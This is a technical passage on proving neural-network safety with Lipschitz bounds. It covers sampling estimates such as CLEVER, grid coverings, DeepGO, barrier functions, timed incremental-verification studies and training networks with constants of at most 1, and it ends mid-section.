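Weng and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that CLEVER is a tool for a network's designers, who know about any rounding step and can work around it. The designer runs the network with the rounding in place, but computes the gradient as if the rounding left its input unchanged. Weng and colleagues tested this on a 121-layer photograph classifier. Cutting each colour value from 8 bits to 3 lowered the average CLEVER score against the runner-up class from 0.142 to 0.102, and compressing the images lowered it to 0.115. They add that CLEVER uses the raw class scores, which avoids one common source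 of vanishing gradients, and that its random samples are likely to fall outside small flat patches.

This workaround handles staircases that the designer knows about, but not flattened gradients that nobody has noticed. It also leaves out the jumps that rounding creates. Cutting a colour value to 3 bits turns 31 into 0 but leaves 32 unchanged, so a one-step change in the image becomes a 32-step change inside the network. A score that leaves out these jumps isn't a bound for the network in use. Weng and colleagues still describe the score as an estimated lower bound, so they and Goodfellow largely agree on his main point.

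### What statistical confidence covers

Random samples do give an exact confidence bound on the share of the ball where the gradient is longer than at any sampled point. Suppose the gradient exceeds some length in a share q of the ball's volume. The chance that N independent samples all miss that part is (1 − q)ᴺ. For CLEVER's 512,000 samples, this chance falls to 0.1% when q is 0.0000135. So with 99.9% confidence, the gradient is longer than the longest one sampled in at most 0.00135% of the ball.

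That statement is not a proof, because it doesn't limit how steep the network is in the remaining part of the volume. With many input variables, a tiny share of the volume can contain nearly all the inputs that matter. The volume of a ball of 28 by 28 pixel images is proportional to the 784th power of its radius. A ball with 98.6% of the radius therefore has only 0.00135% of the volume, and the statement would still be true if the network were arbitrarily steep everywhere in that smaller ball. With two input variables, the same share of the volume is a disc with only 0.4% of the radius, so samples are much more informative.

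CLEVER's fitted upper limit is a stronger claim than this, but it assumes that the distribution keeps its shape beyond the largest sample. Weng and colleagues tested the fit and, for every network, could not reject it for at least 93% of the images. The test only compares the fitted distribution with the sampled maxima, so it can't detect a steep region that every sample missed.

ReLU networks pose a further difficulty. Weng and colleagues prove that with one hidden layer, the gradient's length takes only finitely many values, because it depends only on which ReLUs are on. As the batches get larger, almost every batch includes a point from the steepest piece, so almost all the maxima are equal. Their distribution doesn't approach a Weibull curve, so the limit theorem used to justify the fit gives no reason to expect the fitted ceiling to be the true constant.

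An estimate from sampled points can be useful for comparing networks or judging whether a proven bound is loose. It can't replace L in the extension proof, even with a confidence level attached to the samples, unless that confidence level also covers the input where the network is steepest.

### Covering a region with checked inputs

Suppose L is a proven Lipschitz bound and the network's output at an input xᵢ lies a distance m from the unsafe region. By the extension proof, every input within m/L of xᵢ is safe, so a single run of the network verifies a small ball around xᵢ. If a collection of such balls covers an input region, it verifies the whole region without an output enclosure.

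Under the largest-change norm, each ball is a cube with side 2m/L. We can therefore cover the unit cube by dividing it into a grid of these smaller cubes and checking the centre of each. With n inputs, this takes

N = (L / 2m)ⁿ

points, with L/2m rounded up to a whole number. If every checked output has a gap of at least 0.1 and L is 10, the balls have radius 0.01 and the points can be 0.02 apart. That is 50 points per dimension, or 2,500 for two inputs and about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ for six.

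At a million runs per second, sampling six input dimensions takes a little over four hours, which is still practical. Eight dimensions take more than a year, and a 28 by 28 image would need about 10¹³³² points.

As with cutting a region into boxes, a smaller L greatly reduces the work. With six inputs, lowering L by 8% cuts the number of points by 39%.

The norm affects the spacing too. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022), a survey of methods for proving controllers safe, gives the rule that neighbouring grid points may be 2τ apart if the gap at each point is at least Lτ. This rule is correct for the largest-change norm, but under the Euclidean norm the centre of a grid cell is √n × τ from the nearest point, so the gap has to be at least √n × Lτ. In the example with six inputs and a Euclidean L of 10, meeting this condition raises the number of grid points from 50 to 123 per dimension,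 and from 16 billion to about 3.5 trillion in total.

No grid is fine enough if the gap shrinks to zero somewhere in the region. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* has this problem because its functions must be zero at a target state and positive everywhere else. The safe balls become arbitrarily small near the target, so the method excludes a small ball around the target from the check.

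Covering a region takes many more random points than grid points. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) distinguishes guarantees based on random samples, which come with a confidence level, from guarantees based on a complete covering, which don't need one. In the two-input example, the grid needed 2,500 points, with cells of side 0.02. A random point can fall anywhere in its cell, so to guarantee that it covers the whole cell, we need 10,000 cells of side 0.01. The chance that N random points leave at least one cell empty is at most 10,000 × e^(−N/10,000), which falls to 0.1% at about 161,000 points.

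Unlike CLEVER's, the confidence level here is the probability that the sampled points cover the region. One can check whether they do after drawing them. If they cover the region and L is a valid bound, the result is a proof.

### DeepGO's adaptive search

A uniform grid places most of its points where the output is far from unsafe. DeepGO, the tool presented in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018), uses the results so far to choose each new point. It searches for the minimum of a function w of the network's output over a region. If w is the gap or a score margin, a positive minimum proves safety.

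With one input, suppose DeepGO has evaluated w at two neighbouring points, y₁ and y₂. Between them, w can't fall faster than K per unit of input, where K is a Lipschitz bound. It therefore stays above a line that slopes down from the first point and another that slopes up to the second. The lines meet at

x = (y₁ + y₂)/2 − (w(y₂) − w(y₁))/(2K),

at a height of

z = (w(y₁) + w(y₂))/2 − K(y₂ − y₁)/2.

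With several sampled points, the lines form a sawtooth below the graph of w. The lowest tip of the sawtooth is a proven lower bound on the minimum, and the lowest value of w found so far is an upper bound. DeepGO evaluates w at the point where the lowest tip occurs, which replaces that tip with two higher ones. It repeats this until the two bounds are close enough.

For example, let w(x) = |x − 0.3| + 0.02 for x between 0 and 1, and let K be 2, twice the true constant. The values at the ends are 0.32 and 0.72. Lines drawn down from these values with slopes −2 and 2 meet in a tip at x = 0.4, at a height of −0.48, so w might still be negative. Its value at 0.4 is 0.12, and adding this point gives two new tips, both at a height of −0.18. After 9 evaluations in total, the lowest tip is at 0.009, which proves that w is positive. A uniform grid based on the smallest value of w, 0.02, would need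 50 points.

With more inputs, DeepGO nests these searches. To evaluate one value of the first input, it runs a complete search over the second, and each step of that search requires a complete search over the third, and so on. If every search took 9 steps, eight inputs would require 9⁸, or about 43 million, runs of the network. The adaptive search reduces the number of steps in each search, but the number of runs still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

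In return, the number of neurons hardly matters, except that larger networks take longer to run. On six networks with two inputs and 100 to 1,000 neurons, Ruan and colleagues report times of 0.4 to 15.1 seconds. Reluplex took nearly 14 minutes on the network with 200 neurons and timed out on four of the others. Ruan and colleagues took the Reluplex times from an earlier paper, in which it ran on a more powerful computer than their laptop.

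They also tested seven digit classifiers with up to 19 layers, letting 8 of an image's 196 pixels take any value. One network was 99.95% confident that an image showed a zero. DeepGO found that no setting of the eight pixels could lower this below about 74%, so the network would always classify the image as a zero. Another network's confidence that an image showed a nine could fall to 1.8%. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) names the number of varied inputs as the method's main restriction.

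DeepGO has an option that speeds up the search but loses the proof. Ruan and colleagues propose replacing K with the steepest slope found so far between neighbouring points, multiplied by a factor slightly above 1. They argue that this doesn't affect convergence, because the estimate eventually exceeds the true constant. But the search stops after finitely many steps, when the estimate may still be too low. For example, w(x) = |2x − 1| equals 1 at both ends of the interval from 0 to 1, so the first estimate of K is 0 and the resulting bounds would put w at 1 everywhere, although it falls to 0 in the middle. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same update rule. Keeping K fixed at a proven bound preserves the proof.

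### One-step guarantees in a feedback loop

So far the network has acted once. A controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes the state from which it next acts. Write F for one full step, consisting of the network's command and the system's response. If F has a Lipschitz bound of 1.1, two starting states that differ by d may differ by 1.1d after one step, 1.21d after two, and

1.1⁵⁰ d ≈ 117d

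after fifty. If a verified trajectory always stays at least 0.1 from danger, the Lipschitz argument only protects starting states within 0.1/117, or about 0.00085. At ten steps per second, that covers five seconds of operation.

If disturbances also add an error of up to e at every step, these errors can accumulate to about 1,164e over fifty steps.

The true difference between trajectories may be far smaller than the bound allows. Suppose the state is a single number x, the network commands u = −10x, and each step moves the state to x + 0.01u. The state's own contribution has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and the command's has 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, which add up to the bound of 1.1. But the command pushes the state back towards zero, so the next state is exactly 0.9x. After fifty steps, a difference between two starting states has shrunk to about 0.5% of its original size, while the bound allows it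 to grow 117-fold. The gap is this large because the bound leaves out the sign of the correction, and the resulting error compounds with each step.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function removes the need to follow the trajectory. It assigns a number h(x) to every state x, and this number is negative for all unsafe states. If h(F(x)) ≥ 0 whenever h(x) ≥ 0, then by induction a system that starts with h ≥ 0 has h ≥ 0 after every step. The proof has to cover every state with h ≥ 0, but only for a single step.

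In the example, let the safe states be those with |x| ≤ 1, and let h(x) = 1 − |x|. We need to show that h(F(x)) is at least zero for all x between −1 and 1. Suppose we know only that F has a Lipschitz bound of 1.1, and we can run it at states we choose. Since h has a Lipschitz constant of 1, h(F(x)) also has a bound of 1.1. At each state we check, h(F(x)) is at least 0.1, so it stays at or above zero within a distance of 0.1/1.1, or about 0.091, on either side. Eleven evenly spaced states therefore cover the whole range and prove that the system stays safe forever if it starts in a safe state. This calculation uses the loose factor of 1.1 once instead of fifty times.

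For continuous-time systems, the usual condition is that h's rate of change is at least −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. This lets h fall while it is positive but not pass through zero. For example, if α(h) = h, then h(t) is always at least h(0)e^(−t).

The same idea works with exact verifiers. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) argue that a guarantee for a limited time is often not enough, since a car's cruise control must be safe however long the trip is. They start from a control strategy and a set of states for which a theorem prover has shown that the strategy never causes a collision. A network verifier then checks that the strategy allows the network's next command from every state in the set. This single-step check is enough to give the network the same guarantee for unlimited time.

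### Barrier functions learned from samples

Finding a suitable h by hand is difficult, so several groups train a network to represent it and then use a covering argument to prove its properties. Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, start with recordings of an expert operating the system safely. They place a small ball around every recorded state and surround the union of these balls with a thin layer. Training requires h to be at least γ_safe at the recorded states and at most −γ_unsafe at points sampled from the layer. If every point in the layer lies within ε̄ of a sample and

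ε̄ < γ_unsafe / L,

then h is negative throughout the layer. The proof is the covering argument, with γ_unsafe as the gap. The layer thus separates the states that h certifies from everything the expert never visited.

The requirements can conflict. Since h must fall from γ_safe to −γ_unsafe over a short distance, its Lipschitz constant L can't be too small. For example, if γ_safe and γ_unsafe are both 1, and ε̄ and the radius of the balls around the recorded states are both 0.1, L must be at least roughly 2/0.2 = 10, but the covering condition requires it to be below 10. Sampling the layer twice as densely solves this, since L must then lie between about 13 and 20.

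The condition on h's rate of change depends on h's gradient, so proving it requires a second covering argument, with a Lipschitz bound on the gradient. Robey and colleagues therefore require h to be smooth, which rules out ReLU networks. They tested the method on a planar problem and on two drones avoiding a collision, with demonstrations from a known barrier function in one test and from people playing a video game in another. For the planar problem, they confirmed by computation that all the conditions of their theorem held.

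*Learning a Formally Verified Control Barrier Function* applies a similar approach to systems with random disturbances. The condition for these systems also involves h's second derivatives, so the training procedure limits the Lipschitz constants of the network, its first derivatives and its second derivatives. With those limits, a finite set of training points covers the whole state space, and there is no separate verification step after training.

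Robey and colleagues assume that the system's equations are known. Anand and Zamani (2023), in *Formally Verified Neural Network Control Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems*, learn the barrier function together with a controller for systems whose equations are unknown. Nejati, Lavaei and colleagues (2023) use recorded trajectories to check a room's temperature, a jet engine compressor and an electric motor, and obtain guarantees that hold with a stated confidence. Collecting the data can be laborious because, as *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* points out, such methods require the operator to start the real system repeatedly from different states.

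The larger difficulty is finding L, because nobody can compute a Lipschitz bound for the system without its equations. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) assumes that a valid bound is known and cites methods that estimate one from data. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (2021) describes such a method, which fits a reverse Weibull distribution to sampled slopes, as CLEVER does. A guarantee that relies on this estimate has the same weakness that Goodfellow identified in CLEVER, even if the rest of the proof is sound.

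The estimate may be reasonable for a system with two or three state variables, but results on larger problems have been poor. Weng and colleagues tried an older method based on slopes between pairs of random points. On one digit classifier, it implied an average safe distance of 9.9, although attacks succeeded at an average distance of 2.4.

Not knowing the true system also limits what can be proved with a learned model of it. If the model and the true system have Lipschitz bounds L₁ and L₂, the model's error at a new state is at most its error at the nearest recorded state plus (L₁ + L₂) times the distance between the two states. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh, 2025) derives sharper bounds of this type for a special kind of network, assuming that the true system's Lipschitz constant is known. In a test with several moving agents,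 the method reduced the average collision rate from 1.8% to 1.1%.

To reduce the number of samples, *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) divides the states into q layers according to the value of h and chooses a different sample spacing for each. If the random samples cover each layer with confidence 1 − θ, the overall confidence is at least (1 − θ)^q. With ten layers and θ = 0.001, this bound is about 99%. This figure doesn't account for errors in the Lipschitz constants, which the procedure estimates first.

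*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) uses the covering argument to prove that switching between two barrier functions is safe. When a barrier function fails in one part of the state space, the method replaces it there. It evaluates the old and new functions on a grid over the boundary where the switch happens, then adds L times the grid spacing to the largest value to get an upper bound. The grid doesn't need to cover the rest of the state space.

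In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) avoid the computation that exhaustive checking requires by using a monitor to check only the states the system reaches during operation. This means there is no proof beforehand that all of those states will be safe.

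## Timed experiments on reusing a verified result

Once an engineer knows the extension radius, applying the Lipschitz rule to new inputs takes little more than measuring a distance. The rule's practical value depends on how often it succeeds and how much time it saves compared with other ways of reusing an old proof. Two studies timed how long it took to re-check a network after its input region changed, but only Wei and Liu's included a Lipschitz check.

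### The test vehicle

Cheng and Yan first trained their vehicle's steering network on CIFAR-10 photographs, enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels. They then replaced its last layer and retrained it on hand-labelled images from the track. Because of the limits of existing verification tools, they verified only the layers after the convolutions. The inputs in their proof are the convolutional layers' outputs, so the guarantee doesn't include a bound on how far a camera image may change.

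Whenever driving produced values outside the verified range, Cheng and Yan widened the range to include them and checked the property again. They did this for four networks in a series, each made by slightly retraining the one before.

To save time, the experiments reused the enclosures that the verifier ReluVal had computed for individual layers during the original proof. If the values from the enlarged region still fit inside the old enclosure at one layer, the later layers need no further checking.

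In the paper's small example network, interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 12 for the neuron n₄ on the original square, where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. On the enlarged square, interval arithmetic gives 12.4, which exceeds the old limit, but the true maximum is only 6.2. An exact solver can find this maximum from the first two layers alone, so the old proof still holds. If the values had exceeded the old limits, the verifier could have computed new enclosures layer by layer until one fell inside the old enclosure for the same layer.

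Loose enclosures help this method but hurt the Lipschitz rule. On the original square, n₄ never exceeds 6, so the recorded limit of 12 leaves it plenty of room to grow. But if n₄ were the network's output and 12 the highest safe value, the output gap would be zero and the Lipschitz rule couldn't extend the proof.

Re-checking the four networks took 5.27%, 0.72%, 0.16% and 1.34% of the original verification time, so it was 19 to 625 times as fast. When the weights changed, re-checking took 37.52%, 4.19%, 4.68% and 8.52%. These last figures include only the slowest of several separate checks, assuming they all run in parallel.

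None of these results test the Lipschitz rule, which Cheng and Yan didn't use on the vehicle. They also don't report how far the input bounds widened, so we can't work out whether the rule would have succeeded.

### The human-motion predictor

Wei and Liu tested the Lipschitz check on a network that takes a person's last three velocities and predicts the next three. Each velocity has three components, so the network has nine inputs and nine outputs. It has four layers, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer.

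The input velocities stay below 1, and consecutive ones differ by less than 0.1. Every predicted velocity must stay below 5, and consecutive predictions must differ by less than 10. The second requirement is redundant because any two numbers between −5 and 5 differ by less than 10.

The input region grew over 100 time steps as the limit on one component of the latest velocity rose by 0.001 per step, from about 0.9 to 1. The verifier divided the region into 250 pieces, which Wei and Liu call branches. The baseline method divided the region from scratch at every step.

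Branch reuse keeps the old division and recomputes the enclosure only for branches that have grown. The Lipschitz check can avoid some of these recomputations. If every point of a branch is still within the extension radius of the branch as last verified, the old result still holds. Otherwise, the program computes a new enclosure and a new radius.

| Method | Average time | Speed-up | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
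| Dividing the region afresh | 11.234 s | 1 | 99.93% |
| Branch reuse | 2.439 s | 4.6 | 100.0% |
| Branch reuse and Lipschitz check | 1.443 s | 7.8 | 100.0% |
| Branch reuse and regions enlarged in advance | 1.326 s | 8.5 | 97.06% |
| All three | 0.954 s | 11.8 | 97.01% |

Most of the saving comes from branch reuse. Adding the Lipschitz check makes the program 1.7 times as fast as with branch reuse alone. Wei and Liu describe the two steps as reducing the time to about 1/3 and then 1/10, but their measurements give 22% and 13%. Their headline figure of "up to 100×" comes from an experiment in which only the last layer's weights changed. That experiment did not use a Lipschitz check, and the average time fell from 11.402 to 0.121 seconds.

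Coverage is the share of randomly sampled inputs that fall in a verified branch. At 100% coverage, every sampled input fell in one, but the verifier may not have proved every branch safe.

The times don't include calculating L, which Wei and Liu did beforehand with LipSDP. This is reasonable for a network with fixed weights, because the same L can be used in every later check. However, they don't say which version of LipSDP they used, and the coupled version can return a value below the true constant. They also don't report the value of L or how many branches passed the check.

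The task may have suited the Lipschitz check, because a good predictor's outputs should be similar to its inputs. When the inputs stay below 1, the outputs are probably well below the limit of 5. Even so, if the averages are per time step, as seems likely, 1.4 seconds is too slow for a robot working beside a person.

### Larger networks and faster changes

Wei and Liu repeated the test with 3 to 7 layers, 20 to 120 neurons per hidden layer, and 50 to 250 branches. They also let up to five of the nine inputs change and made the changes up to five times as fast.

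The Lipschitz check saved less time on deeper and wider networks. Wei and Liu attribute this to the Lipschitz constant, which grows with the size of the network. Computed bounds can also become looser as layers are added, so a tighter bound might restore some of the savings. The time saved by branch reuse didn't depend much on network size, because most of it comes from not having to divide the region again.

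Faster changes also reduced the gain. For example, an extension radius of 0.005 lasts five steps if the region grows by 0.001 per step, but only one step if it grows by 0.005. The number of changing inputs made little difference, as expected under the largest-change norm, where changing five inputs by 0.001 each is no larger a change than changing one by 0.001. Under the Euclidean norm, changing all five is about 2.2 times as large a change.

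### The dimming image

In another test, each step darkened every pixel of an image by 1/256. The classifier had to keep its answer when any pixel changed by up to 2/256. The verifier easily found violations in some branches, because it is hard to train a classifier that stays robust when an image darkens that much.

The Lipschitz check needs a verified result to start from, so Wei and Liu couldn't demonstrate it on this task. Branch reuse, which doesn't need a verified result, reduced the average time from 64.014 to 36.885 seconds.

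Even with a verified starting point, the Lipschitz check might have saved little. Each pixel changes by about 0.0039 per step, so an extension radius smaller than that wouldn't cover even one step. The three-layer digit classifier that Shi and colleagues tested had a norm product of 3,257, which gives a radius of about 0.0031 for a score margin of 10.

### Regions enlarged in advance

An engineer who expects a region to grow can verify a larger one from the start. Wei and Liu enlarge each branch by a fixed offset and compute its enclosure. As long as the branch stays inside the enlarged version, the result holds without a Lipschitz bound.

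The motion predictor experiment used an offset of 0.001, the amount the region grows in one step. Each enlarged branch therefore covers one further step, so the program should need about half as many enclosures. Adding this method to branch reuse reduced the time by 46%. Coverage fell to 97.06% because larger branches have larger enclosures, and some enclosures no longer fitted inside the safe set.

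This is the fairest available comparison between the Lipschitz check and a method that doesn't need L, because both ran on the same network with the same changes. Enlarging the branches took 8% less time but left about 3% of the sampled inputs unverified. I would therefore be wary of calling it usefully faster, especially since the comparison covers only one task.

 

Wei and Liu suggest computing the next enlarged region in the background while the current one is in use. If a region takes T seconds to compute and stays valid for D seconds after the computation starts, it is usable for only D − T seconds. A new computation must therefore start at least every D − T seconds, which requires at least T/(D − T) parallel processes. For D = 10 and T = 8, four processes are needed. The paper's formula can't be right, because it gives fewer processes as T increases.

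### Reusing a complete verifier's search

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presented IVAN, a tool that speeds up complete verifiers when a network's weights change but the input region stays the same.

When a complete verifier branches on the states of ReLUs, its splits form a tree, and the cases at the ends are called leaves. IVAN starts from the leaves of the tree built in an earlier run instead of from the undivided problem. In one small example, this reduces the number of cases analysed from nine to five.

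Reusing the whole tree can't save much more than half the work, because a tree with n leaves has only 2n − 1 cases in total. IVAN therefore also removes splits that helped little in the old proof, which reduces the example to three cases.

Ugare and colleagues tested networks with 300 to 9,508 neurons after rounding their weights to 16 or 8 bits. On image classifiers, IVAN was between 1.25 and 4.43 times as fast as a search from scratch, with a geometric mean of 2.4. On the ACAS Xu networks, it was 9.5 times as fast with 16-bit weights and 3.1 times as fast with 8-bit weights. However, after random changes of 10% to every weight, IVAN was slower than a search from scratch on four of the five image classifiers.

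A poor starting tree slows IVAN down but can't produce a false proof, because IVAN analyses every leaf again for the new network. The Lipschitz rule skips that analysis, so its result depends entirely on L being valid.

IVAN's idea could also work for larger input regions, though its experiments don't include them. Each split covers both states of a ReLU, so the leaves together cover any input region. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) applies a similar method to a series of robustness questions about one network, using the leaves from one search to start the next.

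A later tool, Olive, first examines the leaves that seem most likely to contain a counterexample. In 2025, *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, tested it on 15 altered networks with 512 to 6,756 neurons. Olive's average speed-up over a search from scratch ranged from 1.7 to 36 times, compared with 1.6 to 3.6 times for IVAN.

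Olive's advantage comes mainly from properties that turn out to be false, because the search can stop at the first counterexample. When the property holds, Olive is about as fast as IVAN, and these smaller speedups are the relevant ones for extending a safety proof. Zhang and colleagues also chose problems whose original search trees were fairly large, so methods that reuse those trees had more to reuse.

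### Facts that hold only for smaller regions

In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) reuse a different part of the search. When their verifier finds that a combination of ReLU states can't lead to a violation, it records the combination as a conflict so that later searches on the same network can skip it.

They prove that this is sound if the new input region lies inside the old one and the set of forbidden outputs hasn't grown. But extending a proof to nearby inputs means including inputs outside the old region. In the earlier network, f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(10x − 10), outputs above 2 are forbidden. The second ReLU is never on for inputs from 0 to 0.5, so the verifier can record "second ReLU on" as a conflict. If it kept this conflict for inputs from 0 to 1.5, it would skip every input above 1 and miss the unsafe output f(1.5)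 = 6.5.

Cheng and Yan noticed a similar problem with solvers based on integer programming. These solvers add constraints called cuts to speed up the search, and the cuts can become invalid when the input region grows.

Conflicts are still useful for finding how far a prediction stays stable. Elsaleh and colleagues ran a binary search over distances from an image and reused only conflicts found at larger distances. On a digit classifier with 512 neurons, reuse cut the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a 1.35-fold speed-up. The search found the stable distance to within 0.001 for 185 of 1,000 images before the time limit, compared with 160 without reuse. The Lipschitz formula gives only a lower limit on this distance, but once L is known, it needs one run of the network and a division.

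The largest speed-up in these experiments, 1.92 times, came from checking safety certificates for a spacecraft docking system. The verifier repeatedly cut difficult regions in half, so each new region lay inside an old one. The average time over 491 problems fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds.

### Missing comparisons

The speed-ups from these studies don't form a ranking, because each study used its own networks, computer and baseline.

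| Study | What changed | Network | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and Yan | Input region grew | Layers after the convolutions | 19 to 625 |
| Wei and Liu, with Lipschitz check | Input region grew | 4 layers, 100 neurons per hidden layer | 7.8 |
| Ugare and colleagues | Weights | 300 to 9,508 neurons | 1.25 to 9.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Weights | 512 to 6,756 neurons | 1.7 to 36 |
| Elsaleh and colleagues, digit classifier | Input region shrank | 512 neurons | 1.35 |

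Comparisons within a single study are more informative. Wei and Liu's results show what the Lipschitz check adds to branch reuse, but they never ran the check alone. Ugare and colleagues mention both earlier studies without testing against them. They describe Wei and Liu's work as covering changes to the last layer, although it also covers changes to the input region and to all the weights.

None of these studies compares the Lipschitz rule with reusing layer enclosures, or with a complete verifier that checks an enlarged region starting from an old search tree. If a modern verifier can check the enlarged region from scratch in a fraction of a second, reuse can save little time.

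A simple calculation shows what such a comparison would have to measure. Let T_L be the time needed to compute L, T_v the time for one full re-check, and p the share of changes for which the Lipschitz rule succeeds. If applying the rule takes almost no time, it pays off after N changes when

N × p × T_v > T_L.

For example, LipSDP-Neuron took 735 seconds on a network with 3,000 neurons. If a full re-check took 10 seconds and the rule succeeded half the time, it would take 147 changes to save as much time as the calculation used. If the rule succeeded only once in a hundred times, it would take 7,350 changes. Neither Cheng and Yan nor Wei and Liu report p, the fraction of changes for which the rule succeeds.

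## Training experiments with small Lipschitz constants

An engineer who can retrain a network can build it so that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 whatever weights training produces, and then doesn't have to compute a bound afterwards. The extension radius is then at least the output gap. But the retrained network is a new function, so a verifier has to prove every property again.

The usual approach makes each layer 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its constant is at most 1, so the product of the layers' constants is also at most 1. For ordinary networks, that product is so loose partly because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. Orthogonal weight matrices, which are square matrices W with WᵀW = I, avoid this looseness because they preserve the length of every vector. Brau and colleagues sort the methods by whether they impose the limit in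 the training loss, the layer's formula or the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights).

### A penalty on the weights

Parseval networks, which Cissé and colleagues introduced in 2017, add a penalty to the training loss for every weight matrix:

(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the norm is the Frobenius norm and β sets the strength. The penalty is zero only if W is orthogonal. Brau and colleagues show that one training step on the penalty alone, with a suitable step size, replaces W with W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)). This changes each singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2. For example, 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98, and it never passes 1.

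The same formula is a known algorithm for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix, and some other methods use it inside their layers. According to the *Technical Appendix of "1-Lipschitz Layers Compared"* (2024), three steps often suffice during training, and the finished network uses more, such as 15.

In Parseval networks, the orthogonality penalty competes with the classification loss, so the weights end up close to orthogonal but aren't guaranteed to be orthogonal. If each of 20 layers had a spectral norm of 1.05, the product of the norms would be about 2.65. An engineer therefore can't assume a Lipschitz constant of 1 and has to bound the norms after training.

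### Layers that are 1-Lipschitz by construction

A reparameterized layer stores a matrix P that training can change freely, and computes its weights from P with a formula that keeps their spectral norm at or below 1. In *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, Prach and Lampert (2022) use a formula that only rescales the columns of P. Their layer, called AOL, divides column i of P by √rᵢ, where rᵢ is the sum of the absolute values in row i of PᵀP.

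To see why this works, let the input change by v. Dividing the columns by √rᵢ has the same effect as replacing v with w, where wᵢ = vᵢ/√rᵢ, and then multiplying by P. The squared length of the output change is

‖Pw‖² = Σ Mᵢⱼ wᵢ wⱼ ≤ Σ |Mᵢⱼ| (wᵢ² + wⱼ²)/2 = Σ rᵢ wᵢ² = Σ vᵢ² = ‖v‖².

The inequality holds because 2ab is never more than a² + b², and the next step uses the symmetry of M. The output therefore never changes by more than the input does.

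The matrix with rows (1, −2), (−2, 1) and (1, −1) gives an M with rows (6, −5) and (−5, 6). The absolute values in each row of M sum to 11, so the layer divides the matrix by √11, the matrix's spectral norm. An input change along (1, −1) then keeps its length, but one along (1, 1) shrinks to 30% of its length. No input change shrinks if the columns are orthogonal, and Prach and Lampert find that training produces nearly orthogonal columns because such columns fit the data better.

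The AOL formula needs its square root. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) summarizes the formula without it, and that version would turn the one-entry matrix 0.1 into 10.

Cayley layers produce exactly orthogonal weights. They compute W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ from a skew-symmetric matrix A (one where Aᵀ = −A). For any vector y, y·Ay is then zero, so (I − A)y and (I + A)y have the same length. Since W maps (I + A)y to (I − A)y, it preserves lengths.

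### An optimizer that keeps weights orthogonal

LipNeXt starts with orthogonal matrices and updates them without leaving the set of orthogonal matrices. An ordinary training step subtracts a multiple of the gradient, and the result is generally not orthogonal. Hu and colleagues instead keep only the part of the gradient that points along the set, express it as a skew-symmetric matrix A, and multiply W by

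exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …,

which is orthogonal for every skew-symmetric A. For a 2 by 2 matrix, it is a rotation.

Computing the full series is slow, but large networks train with small steps, which need only the first few terms. If the Frobenius norm of A is below 0.05, the program stops after the A² term, and it keeps more terms for larger steps. Stopping after A² causes a small error. A 2 by 2 update that should only rotate vectors by an angle θ also lengthens them by a fraction of about θ⁴/8, which is at most two parts in ten million under this limit. These errors all have the same sign, so they accumulate. The program therefore replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after each epoch (one pass through the training data).

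The other parts of the network have to preserve lengths too, which rules out most image filters. Hu and colleagues prove that a filter acting on a single channel, with wrap-around edges, preserves lengths only if it has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which means it can only shift the image and perhaps flip its signs. LipNeXt therefore has no learned filters. Each layer shifts some channels by one position, mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices, and takes the absolute value of three quarters of them. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

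### Training for a larger score margin

A small Lipschitz constant does not by itself guarantee a large certified radius. Dividing all of a classifier's scores by its Lipschitz bound L reduces the bound to 1, but it also shrinks the score margin by a factor of L, so the certified radius stays the same. Prach and Lampert note that rescaling a trained network this way doesn't give satisfactory results. They also trained a simple convolutional network without limiting its Lipschitz constant. It classified 83.4% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but its certified accuracy was 0% at every radius they tested.

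Training therefore has to enlarge the margin while the constant stays fixed. The loss function of Prach and Lampert subtracts an offset u from the correct class's score, divides all the scores by a "temperature" t, applies the usual cross-entropy loss and multiplies the result by t. With two classes, this comes to

t × log(1 + e^((u − M)/t)),

where M is the correct class's score minus the other. For a 1-Lipschitz network, certifying a distance ε requires M to exceed √2 ε, so an offset of √2 aims at a distance of 1. With t = 1/4, an image that the network classifies correctly by a margin of only 0.1 has a loss of 1.32. The loss falls to 0.17 at a margin of √2 and 0.02 at a margin of 2. Without the offset, the loss at 0.1 would be only 0.13, and training would have little reason to enlarge the margin.

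Prach and Lampert trained one small AOL network on CIFAR-10 with each of five offsets, changing t in proportion to the offset. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Distances are Euclidean, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

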